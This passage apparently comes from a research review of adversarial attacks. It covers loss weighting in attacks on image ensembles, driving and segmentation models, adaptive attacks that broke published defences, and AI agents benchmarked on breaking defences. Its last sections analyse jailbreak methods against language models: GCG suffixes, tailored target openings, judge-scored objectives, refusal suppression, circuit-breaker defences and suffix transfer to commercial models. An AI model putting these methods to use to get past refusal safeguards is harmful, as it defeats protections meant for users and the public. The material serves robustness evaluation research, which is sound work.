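| Min-max | 35.75 | 51.56 | 27.53 | 41.20 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 25.16 | 44.76 | 18.87 | 34.24 |
| Task Oriented MOO | 38.01 | 51.10 | 30.65 | 40.41 |

Multiple-gradient descent did worse than equal weights because it gave 53% of the weight to one network, EfficientNet. EfficientNet received this much because its gradient was the shortest, with an average length of 0.98 compared with 4.29 to 7.35 for the others. The attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of the images but GoogLeNet on only 37%. With Task Oriented MOO, these figures were 53% and 49%.

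The goals didn't conflict much. The average cosine similarity between any two networks' gradients was 0.34 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. With the gradients' average angles and lengths, an exact calculation would give EfficientNet all of the weight. The resulting step would still raise every loss, but it would be the same as in an attack on EfficientNet alone, so a direction that improves every goal can still be a poor choice.

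When Bui and colleagues attacked four ResNet-18 networks instead, the gradients had similar lengths and multiple-gradient descent beat equal weights by 32.50% to 28.17%, which supports their explanation. Task Oriented MOO reached 41.01%. Rescaling the gradients to equal length before averaging them would be another useful test, since it might fix the imbalance without any penalty.

Most of the gain over equal weights doesn't depend on knowing which models an image already fools. With cross-entropy, min-max weighting gained 7.5 of the 9.8 points without that information. It fooled each network slightly more often on average than the attack that checks which models are already fooled, but it fooled them all with the same image less often. Checking added 2.3 points with cross-entropy and 3.1 with the margin loss.

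Cross-entropy beat the margin under every weighting, although a perfect search should minimize the margin. This is surprising, since the margin usually does at least as well against a single robust model. It happens possibly because the four networks differ in which wrong class they score highest, so the margin pushes the image towards several wrong classes at once, while cross-entropy doesn't single one out.

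The comparison also favours the more elaborate methods because it doesn't equalise running time. Task Oriented MOO took 1.96 seconds per image and equal weighting took 0.64, so an attacker could run equal weighting three times in the same period. Bui and colleagues hadn't optimised their code for speed, but a comparison with equal running times would still be useful. Random variation is a smaller concern, because results varied across five random seeds by much less than the gap between the two methods.

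AutoAttack fooled all four networks on 30.71% of the images. It attacked the average of the networks' predictions as if they came from one model, and that average can be wrong while some of the networks are still right. The result is therefore not evidence that AutoAttack's search is weak.

### When one goal is much easier than the others

The clearest evidence of wasted effort comes from ImageNet, where Bui and colleagues attacked groups of three networks with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 20 steps. The table shows how often an untargeted attack fooled all three.

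| Group | Equal weights | Multiple-gradient descent | Task Oriented MOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three robust networks | 48.58% | 48.68% | 49.80% |
| Two robust networks and one ordinary network | 34.24% | 44.76% | 49.46% |

Equal weighting fooled the ordinary network on 99.78% of the images but did much worse on the two robust ones. Correcting the weights gained 15.2 points in the mixed group and only 1.2 in the robust group.

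With targeted attacks, the gains were only 0.4 and 0.1 points, probably because of the loss function. In a targeted attack, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as a model becomes confident in the target class, so a model that is already fooled has little further effect on the perturbation. In an untargeted attack, the gradient with respect to the logits stays large after the model errs, so the weighting rule has to reduce that model's influence.

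Focusing on the hardest goal can also waste effort if that goal can't be met. Bui and colleagues tested this by applying one perturbation to several CIFAR-10 images. They could rarely fool the network on every image in a group, so they reported the average success rate.

| Images sharing a perturbation | Equal weights | Min-max | Multiple-gradient descent | Task Oriented MOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
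| 4 | 37.52% | 50.13% | 43.80% | 48.00% |
| 8 | 30.34% | 33.68% | 35.92% | 39.31% |
| 20 | 24.31% | 14.73% | 26.83% | 30.12% |

Min-max weighting was best with four images but far behind with 20. A larger group is more likely to include an image that no shared perturbation can break, and min-max keeps putting weight on that image. Min-max was also designed to improve the worst result, while this test measured the average. Task Oriented MOO did better with larger groups on this ResNet-18, but on EfficientNet with 20 images it reached 30.41%, compared with 33.49% for equal weights.

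A third test required one perturbation to work under seven transformations, such as flips, cropping and rotation. Task Oriented MOO succeeded on all seven for 31.10% of the images, min-max for 30.54% and equal weights for 25.98%. When the transformations were random, min-max was slightly ahead. These tests support adjusting the weights, but they don't show that any one rule for doing so is always best.

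The advantage also mostly disappeared on networks the attack had not used. Bui and colleagues made perturbations for three networks, then tried them on a group that included only one of the three. Task Oriented MOO fooled every network in the group on 25.13% of the images, while equal weights did so on 25.03%.

### Steering and speed in driving models

Some models output numbers instead of classes, so an attack's success can't be judged by a margin between classes. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) attacked driving models that take a camera image and output steering and acceleration. It measured how far a perturbation moved each output in a chosen direction.

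The experiments used 14 short videos, seven from a simulator and seven from real roads, with 15 to 66 frames each. One perturbation had to work across a whole video, so the attack had two goals on every frame.

UniAda adapts the weights by checking which output is lagging behind:

```
progress ratio = current loss / starting loss
lag            = progress ratio / average progress ratio of the outputs
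target length  = average length of the weighted gradients × lag^10
```

The attack tries to lower both losses. It adjusts each output's weight so that the length of the output's weighted gradient moves closer to its target. Suppose the steering loss has fallen to 80% of its starting value and the acceleration loss to 40%. Their lags are 1.33 and 0.67, which become about 18 and 0.02 when raised to the tenth power. The weight therefore shifts strongly towards steering.

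Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack with only one output in its loss, which tests whether the second goal helps or hinders the attack. The table also includes their results for a joint attack with equal weights. CILRS is a model for the simulated videos, and MotionTransformer is one for the real videos. The figures are average changes in the intended direction, with acceleration converted to km/h.

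| Model and output | That output alone | Both, equal weights | Both, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS, steering | 23.7° | 22.2° | 29.2° |
| CILRS, acceleration | 19.5 km/h | 21.9 km/h | 23.0 km/h |
| MotionTransformer, steering | 3.26° | 3.08° | 3.54° |
| MotionTransformer, acceleration | 9.82 km/h | 1.13 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

(The paper's main results give 22.3 km/h instead of 23.0 for adaptive weights on CILRS.)

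With adaptive weights, the joint attack beat the single-output attack on all four measures. A perfect search for the largest steering change would do at least as well on steering as a search that also targeted acceleration. The single-output searches must therefore have missed the strongest attacks, and the second goal helped the joint search find stronger ones.

With equal weights, the joint attack did worse than the single-output attack on three of the four measures. On three of the seven real videos, it moved acceleration in the wrong direction on average. An example on CILRS shows how adaptive weights help. The acceleration error grew quickly at first, then the weights shifted towards steering, and both errors eventually increased.

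Part of the gain may come from step size. UniAda uses the gradient's length as well as its direction, so changing the loss also changes how far each step moves. Tuning the step size separately for the single-output attacks would make the comparison more convincing. The experiments used recorded videos, so they measure changes in the models' outputs, not how a car would behave on the road.

### Every pixel as a goal

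A segmentation model assigns a class to each pixel, so an attack on one photograph can have thousands of goals. Summing cross-entropy over the pixels creates the same problem as attacking a group of models, because pixels that are already misclassified can keep using up part of each step. An attacker can drop those pixels from the loss, but later steps may then make some of them correct again.

Evaluators who combine attacks also have to score each image by the single perturbation that causes the most errors. Suppose one perturbation makes the model misclassify 60 of an image's 100 pixels and another makes it misclassify 50, with 30 in common. The worst result for that image is 40% accuracy. Counting every pixel that is wrong under either attack would give 80 errors and 20% accuracy, but neither perturbation causes that many errors.

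Different losses can still complement each other when they work better on different images. If one attack leaves 40% of the pixels correct on the first image and 70% on the second, its average is 55%. A second attack that leaves 50% and 30% has an average of 40%. Keeping the stronger attack for each image, which is the segmentation version of a union of attacks, lowers the average to 35%.

Attacking segmentation together with another task can create a trade-off. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface pattern of a simulated car against both an object detector and a segmentation model. The table shows the detector's average precision and the overlap between the predicted and true car regions. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

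| Models used to optimise the pattern | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary car) | 93.78 | 83.80 |
| Two detectors | 41.49 | 71.39 |
| A detector and a segmentation model, simple sum | 57.12 | 59.35 |
| The same pair, with realigned gradients | 46.59 | 37.91 |

The realignment turns the models' gradients into perpendicular ones of equal length, then gives more weight to the models that are harder to fool. It beat the simple sum on both tasks. But the pattern still did about five points worse on detection than the one optimised against two detectors. Losing the second detector may account for some of that difference, but the result still contrasts with UniAda, where pursuing both goals improved the results on each.

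### Terms that keep a change realistic

Liu and colleagues also added two terms to their detection loss. A feature term weakens and flattens the detector's internal response to the car, while a smoothness term discourages sharp colour changes between neighbouring points. Removing each term in turn shows whether it helps to fool detectors. These are success rates in the simulator:

| Loss | Detectors used in the search | Convolutional detectors | Transformer detectors |
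|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without the feature term | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
| Without the smoothness term | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |

Both terms help the attack find errors. Liu and colleagues designed the feature term mainly to make the pattern work on unfamiliar detectors, but removing it weakened the attack most on the detectors used in the search, so the term also seems to improve the search.

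The smoothness term makes the pattern more realistic, and it can also help the attack succeed because the test covers many viewing angles and distances. Fine-grained noise can disappear when the car appears small or the angle changes, but a smooth pattern is more likely to survive.

In other attacks, the extra goal affects only the size of the change. Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, presented at CVPR in 2023, searched for errors that change only a few pixels. Their attack sees the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. It keeps two candidate images, makes random variations of them and ranks the results by these rules:

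1. An image that fools the model beats one that doesn't.
2. If both fool the model, the one with the smaller L2 change wins.
3. If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins. (This attack minimises its loss.)

The second goal, keeping the change small, therefore has no effect until the attack has found an error. After that, it can only make the successful change smaller.

Williams and Li also tried the usual Pareto ranking, which treats loss and the size of the change as equally important. In targeted attacks on one robust CIFAR-10 network, the success rate fell from 44.20% to 8.60%. Under this ranking, the search can keep an image with a very small change even if it is far from fooling the model, because no other candidate is better on both goals. The search holds only two candidates, so such an image can take up half of it. In untargeted attacks on the same network, where errors are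 easier to find, the success rate fell only from 84.40% to 82.50%.

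## Which weaknesses does a fixed suite miss?

A fixed suite can miss errors when a defence interferes with the search, for example by scrambling gradients or adding a random step that changes the model's answer from one run to the next. Adding more losses often doesn't help, because the gradients for every loss are computed through the same network. Finding these errors usually takes an adaptive attack, which is designed around how the particular defence works.

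### Why another loss may not help

An attack decides how to change each pixel by combining two quantities for every class:

```
gradient at a pixel = sum over classes j of
    (effect of logit j on the loss) × (effect of the pixel on logit j)
```

Changing the loss changes its gradient with respect to the logits, but not the logits' gradient with respect to the input, which depends on the model. Suppose a defence rounds every logit to the nearest 0.001. The network makes almost exactly the same predictions as before, including its errors, but a tiny change to a pixel no longer changes any logit, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero for cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and every combination of them.

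Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and point out that an attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing the model's outputs at nearby points. One of AutoAttack's attacks doesn't use gradients, so it might catch this trick. But they also argue, as an informal theorem, that for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

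Stopping known attacks is also fairly easy. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini counted over 200 papers on defences, well over half of which already had a defence that worked against existing attack algorithms. Running several similar attacks also does little to find weaknesses that one of them misses. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), three multi-step attacks using cross-entropy all failed on the same network. One left it with 16% accuracy on one dataset, even with a budget large enough to replace the whole image.

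### Thirteen published defences

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defences that covered a range of ideas and reported every result. All thirteen were weaker than their original papers had claimed.

The original researchers had mostly tried to test their defences properly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, although at least three of the thirteen didn't. Many of these tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

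The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences. The budget was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | Earlier attack (%) | New attack (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Averaged gradients over many nearby points |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4 | 0 | Larger steps, more steps, restarts and a second search method |
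| Error-correcting codes | 57 | Under 5 | Removed an unstable calculation, used the margin and targeted each class |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 24 | Under 0.5 | Used a loss that matches how the defence classifies |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50 | 32 | Averaged gradients over the defence's randomness |
| Mixup inference | About 57 | 43.9 | Included the defence's mixing step in the attack |

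Only two of the six new attacks relied on a different loss. For ensemble diversity, most of the improvement came from ordinary settings. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%.

Max-Mahalanobis training is the best example of a defence that may have needed its own loss. It gives each class a target point and predicts the class whose point is closest to the image's features. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by moving those features directly towards the target point of each wrong class in turn. They left open whether the ordinary margin loss would have worked as well, so a preset list of losses might have been enough here too.

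A defence could count as circumvented without its accuracy falling to zero. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the same network without it had 42.5%, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net kept 32%, while the same architecture reached at least 40% with adversarial training alone, probably because ME-Net was trained against an attack too weak to find the worst perturbations and so never learned to resist them.

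### Why a simpler loss can be stronger

Tramèr and colleagues recommend a loss that is easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher value always means a stronger attack. One of the thirteen papers used an inconsistent loss. Its attack raised the highest score that the classifier gave to any wrong class. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 3. Raising both by 3 gives scores of 8 and 6, which doubles the loss but brings the classifier no closer to an error. An attack that compared the scores with each other and targeted each wrong class in turn lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

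Consistency is a useful guide, but an attack can succeed without it. Another of the defences, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks. The simplest attack averages the networks' probabilities and lowers the average for the true class, which can favour the wrong image:

| | Probability of the true class in each network | Average | Majority vote, with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.57 | Wrong |
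| Image B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.43 | Correct |

The attack would select B, although only A fools the defence. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this flaw but tried the attack before building anything more complex, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

Adding more terms to a loss makes it harder to optimise. One of the original papers tested its defence with a sum of four terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight. One of the terms was cross-entropy, and Carlini and Wagner found that its gradient varies so much during a search that no fixed weight suits it throughout. Four terms have three relative weights, so testing every combination of five values for each would take 125 runs.

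A sum of many terms is also harder to debug. If the attack fails, the fault might be in any of the terms, in their weights or in the code. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first of the four terms dominated the rest, but they didn't test this directly. They also noticed that PGD, a simpler attack, succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin, an unusually large gap. When they read the code, they found that this version of PGD left out the sign operation, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. Their own, much simpler attack brought the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

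Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attacker must fool both the model and the detector. Summing the losses for these two goals can make an attack look weaker than it is, because progress on one may set back the other. Summing can still work, however. Tramèr and colleagues added two loss terms to attack a speech-recognition defence and succeeded every time.

### A defence that did well under AutoAttack

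A later defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan in 2024, shows how much a standard evaluation can miss. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule meant to ignore outliers. Its gradients looked meaningful. When an attacker started from a blank image and optimised it towards "cat" with no limit on the perturbation, the result had cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

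In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. Rows four to six of the table each add to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
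| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Search on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and the margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Adapted APGD with cross-entropy | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Best result from either adapted attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The loss mattered much less than the other changes. An adapted attack that used only cross-entropy came within 2.5 points of the one that used the margin loss, and combining the two attacks gained at most 0.4 points more. Repeated runs varied by about two points, so these differences are uncertain. Replacing the defence's unusual combining rule with a plain average during the search produced the biggest single gain on both datasets, apart from switching away from AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

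A simple check would have exposed the weak evaluation. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the defence's original attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

Adaptive attacks can also contain mistakes. Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation, which ran several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The final perturbations were up to ten times the allowed size, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the attack stays within its budget, so any attack that switches losses between stages needs its final perturbation checked against the original image. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and testing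 them with a separate program.

### When AutoAttack is unsuitable

It would be unfair to blame AutoAttack for the whole of that failure, since the defence relies heavily on randomness. *RobustBench* excludes three kinds of model from its leaderboard because no standard attack tests them reliably:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, which give gradient attacks nothing to follow;
- models with random predictions, which make gradients noisy and can change the answer for the same image;
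- models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, which makes gradients difficult or expensive to compute.

Randomness alone doesn't always defeat AutoAttack, which *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found very effective against some randomised groups of networks. The paper also found severe gradient masking in fully differentiable models, so a model can mislead an attack without having an obviously broken component.

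AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard shows the flag beside the model's score. The maintainers then run their own adaptive attacks. If these produce a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists it next to AutoAttack's figure as the model's "best known" robust accuracy.

These corrections are usually tiny for ordinary networks. In 2021, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 models by 0.01 to 0.06 points. The correction was much larger for MeanSparse, a component its developers added to already robust networks. The table compares RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results.

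| Dataset | Original network, best known (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse seemed to improve both networks under AutoAttack. The lower figures come from APGD with an approximate derivative for the added component, and they are slightly below the networks' results without MeanSparse. Changing how the attack computed gradients reversed the conclusion about whether the defence worked.

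### Why evaluators still use fixed suites

Despite these failures, fixed suites are useful because they are easy to run, need no tuning and give every model the same test. They also catch many weak evaluations. AutoAttack, for example, measured lower robustness than published for 48 out of 49 models. An adaptive attack takes expert time, and its result depends partly on the attacker's skill, so defences attacked by different people are harder to compare.

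RobustML, an earlier project without a standard test, collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to check them. According to *RobustBench*, volunteers didn't do this often enough for the site to give a full picture of the field. *RobustBench* therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

Fixed suites are most trustworthy on models whose robustness comes from training alone, without added components that can confuse the attack's search. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in practice, although it scales poorly to larger models, somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Suites are less reliable on unusual defences. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly succeeded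 on two that adaptive attacks broke completely.

### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks may need less expert time in future. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that a person usually runs one on an image model by writing some code that searches by gradient descent. AI agents can now do some of that programming.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial images. It includes 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual perturbation budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

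In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. The benchmark split the work into four steps, which shows where the agent failed.

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the model in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a one-step attack | 13 |
| Succeed with PGD | 11 |

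Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had computed any gradients. Old software caused much of the difficulty, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agent never found the right fix for a defence with misleading gradients. Adding more losses would not have helped with most of these failures.

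By July 2025, success rates had risen considerably. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, reported these figures in the version they presented at ICML:

| Attacker | Research code (%) | Course exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Strongest group of agents | 37 | 87 |

These are the latest published figures for the benchmark, but agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the current rates are probably higher. They shouldn't reach 100%, because some of the defences use adversarial training and may keep more than half of their clean accuracy under any attack. Some defences had published breaks that the agents' models could have seen in training, but Carlini and colleagues thought this mattered little because giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate.

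The cost is already low, with agents in the March tests spending an average of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. *Claudini* (2026), in which agents write attack algorithms for language models, argues that automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence.

Agents have broken more than a third of the research defences in a benchmark that Tramèr helped to build, so the claim he and his colleagues made in 2020, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, now looks too strong. But the March agents followed a plan that people had written, and every successful attack ended in ordinary PGD. The agents automated getting a standard attack to run on an unfamiliar defence, which is often what an adaptive attack requires, but they did not automate the diagnosis of gradients that point the wrong way.

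## Does the choice of loss also hide weaknesses in language models?

Yes, and often far more than in image classifiers. On several language models, replacing the standard loss raised an attack's success rate by 30 percentage points or more. But nearly all of this evidence comes from replacing a poor loss with a better one. Few studies test whether combining losses beats the best single loss, and the closest comparison showed a clear gain on only one of four models.

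### Text instead of pixels

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets one to comply anyway. The automated attacks discussed here search for text, usually added to the request, that makes the model answer it. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply.

An image attack can change a pixel slightly, but text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no intermediate values between them. The attack can only use the gradient to find promising swaps, so it has to test them.

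Success is also harder to define for a language model. A classifier's margin is positive exactly when its answer is wrong. A language model's reply can run to hundreds of tokens, and whether it is harmful depends on the whole text. A second language model, called the judge, usually scores the reply for harm. This score could serve as the margin, since it crosses a threshold exactly when the attack counts as a success, but it is computed on finished text, and ordinary gradients can't pass back through the choice of each token.

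Attackers therefore use a surrogate:

```
goal:       maximise the sum of P(reply | prompt) over all harmful replies
surrogate:  maximise P(fixed opening | prompt)
```

There are too many possible harmful replies to sum their probabilities, so attacks usually maximise a surrogate, the probability that the reply begins with a fixed, agreeable opening. The hope is that a reply that begins this way will go on to answer the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularised this surrogate.

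### How a fixed opening misleads the search

The loss that the search minimises is the negative log probability of the opening, often averaged over its tokens. *Don't Say No* (2024) points out that this average can be low while the first token remains unlikely. The made-up numbers below illustrate this for a ten-token opening.

| | Probability of the first token | Probability of each later token | Average loss | Reply, if the model always picks the likeliest token |
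|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.47 | Starts differently, perhaps with a refusal |
| Prompt B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Starts with the agreeable opening |

The attack would prefer prompt A, although only prompt B produces the opening.

An attack may still fail even if the model produces the opening. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024, *AdvPrefix*) ran 800 standard attacks on four models, labelled the replies by hand, and found that about 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals, but more of the replies were incomplete or unfaithful (for example, off-topic, vague or sarcastic), so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

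They then began the model's response with the opening and let it continue, which is equivalent to a perfect search on this loss. The outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher. The problem here is the loss, so a better optimiser wouldn't fix it.

The surrogate, the likelihood of a fixed opening, can also be low when the attack is working. Llama 3 rarely begins a reply with the first word of the standard opening, and Zhu and colleagues got lower losses and more successful attacks by switching to a word the model uses more often. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) tracked one attack in which the fixed opening became more likely at first, then less likely once the model's replies had turned harmful.

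### Changing the objective

Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with the average score that a judge gives to the model's replies. If the judge is well calibrated, this average is the probability of a harmful reply, which is what the attacker wants to maximise. They estimate its gradient by sampling replies, then making those that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

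They tested it on 200 harmful requests and five open models from 2023 and 2024, keeping the same number of steps and the same search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) from Zou and colleagues. The success rate rose on every model, by 9 to 38 points. With a version of PGD adapted to text, it rose by 5 to 30 points.

Each GCG step takes about nine times as much computation with the new objective, so comparing the attacks after the same number of steps is unfair. Geisler and colleagues also compared them by running time on 50 requests. On Llama 3, the new objective was ahead at most running times, even though the standard attack could take ten times as many steps.

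Zhu and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. They still used an opening but chose it separately for each model and request, looking for one that the model is already fairly likely to produce and tends to follow with a full answer. Geisler and colleagues tested both changes, separately and together, on Llama 3 and on a version defended with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful.

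| What the attack maximises | Llama 3 (%) | With circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the standard opening | 35 | 2 |
| Probability of a tailored opening | 70 | 14 |
| Judge's score, with the standard opening as one sample | 73 | 23 |
| Judge's score, with a tailored opening as one sample | 81 | 48 |

On the undefended model, choosing a better opening captured most of the gain. On the defended one, each change helped a little and both together helped a lot. Someone who tested the defence only with the standard loss would have concluded that it stopped 98% of attacks. (The paper's abstract gives a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model.)

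Changing the loss matters most when the attack decides which candidate to keep. On Llama 3, the standard loss was good enough for proposing changes as long as the attack used the judge-based objective to choose among them. Even random proposals did much better than the standard attack when they were selected with the judge-based objective. Some image attacks similarly use one loss to propose changes and the 0-1 loss to pick the final image.

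### Combined objectives against single ones

Zhu and colleagues' results provide the closest comparison between one objective and several. They ran GCG for 1,000 steps with the standard opening, with one tailored opening, and with four tailored openings at once. With four, the attack maximised their total probability, which took little extra computation. The table shows success rates on 50 requests, averaged over four runs. Each cell gives the rate for 20 added tokens, then for 40.

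| Model | Standard opening (%) | One tailored opening (%) | Four tailored openings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 / 26.1 | 24.0 / 38.6 | 26.0 / 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 / 16.4 | 54.6 / 69.7 | 54.0 / 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 / 16.5 | 45.0 / 53.5 | 60.0 / 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 / 9.5 | 42.0 / 51.0 | 40.0 / 53.3 |

Replacing the standard opening gained 32 points on average. Using four openings instead of one gained another 3, almost all of it on Llama 3.1, and the average difference on the other three models was 0.2 points. The four openings are variants of one kind of loss, so these results are little evidence about combining losses that work differently.

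The longer additions give the search more freedom. On the three newer models, this barely helped with the standard opening but gained 8 to 15 points with a single tailored opening. A stronger search therefore helps only if the loss guides it in a useful direction.

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of loss in a weighted sum. One is based on the probability of a target reply, and the other penalizes a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. On Llama 3, the combined attack succeeded on 58% of 50 requests, compared with 2% for standard GCG.

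Most of that gain must come from adding the refusal term, since the other term is close to the standard loss. It is less clear whether the other term is still necessary. Huang and colleagues tried five weights, including the two extremes that each remove one term. A weight of 0.75 on the refusal term worked best, giving 56% against 50% with equal weights, but the difference is only three requests.

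Geisler and colleagues' objective is also a combination in a sense, because it sums the log probabilities of up to four replies, using weights that change during the search. Adding a random reply to the fixed opening raised the success rate on Llama 3 only from 35% to 36%. The rate reached 73% only after they added a harmful reply found during the search and the model's own most likely reply. Extra terms helped when they reflected what the model was likely to write.

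Other recent attacks are hard to classify as either replacing a loss or combining several. The published version of *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives some parts of the opening more weight than others and adds a term that discourages refusals. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) picks a new target in each round by scoring candidate replies on five criteria, including harmfulness and relevance. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) drops the target text and maximises the probability that the reply is unsafe. Few tests directly compare each term alone with the terms combined, using equal computing time.

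### Summing losses over prompts and models

Standard attacks already combine losses in another way. Zou and colleagues add up the fixed-opening losses for 25 requests to find one piece of text that works on many requests. They also add up the losses for two or four open models to make the text work on models they can't access. One input has to meet all these separate goals, so the attack is multi-objective in the second sense.

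Summing the loss over several requests seemed to help the search. On Llama 2, optimising a separate suffix (added text) for each request succeeded 56% of the time. A single suffix optimised for 25 requests succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones. A perfect search for harmful replies would find a suffix for each request that worked at least as well on that request as the shared one.

However, Huang and colleagues got a similar result without summing. They optimised a suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, while the best suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also finds that more than 1,000 suffixes for Gemma 2, each made for one request, varied widely. Most worked on over 2% of the requests tested, and the strongest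 on 20% to 60%. So part of the benefit of summing may come from avoiding unlucky runs, which an attacker can also do by making many suffixes and keeping the best.

The evidence that summing over models helps an attack transfer to other models is weaker. Zou and colleagues reported these success rates on 388 requests:

| Suffixes | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 1 (%) | Claude 2 (%) | PaLM 2 (%) |
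|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two, each made on two models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One, made on four models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Optimizing a suffix against four models instead of two improved transfer to four of the five targets, but only one suffix was optimized against four models, so luck could explain much of the gain. The highest figures count an attack as successful if any of the four suffixes worked. Transfer also peaked about halfway through the four-model search, then declined as the total loss on the source models kept falling.

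Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the exercise in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, using three suffixes for each group of source models and 13 open models as targets. The suffixes transferred inconsistently, and on average they had no effect on three of the models trained with human or AI preferences. Summing the losses could fail even on the source models. Two of the three suffixes made jointly for two sizes of Llama 2 got no harmful replies from either.

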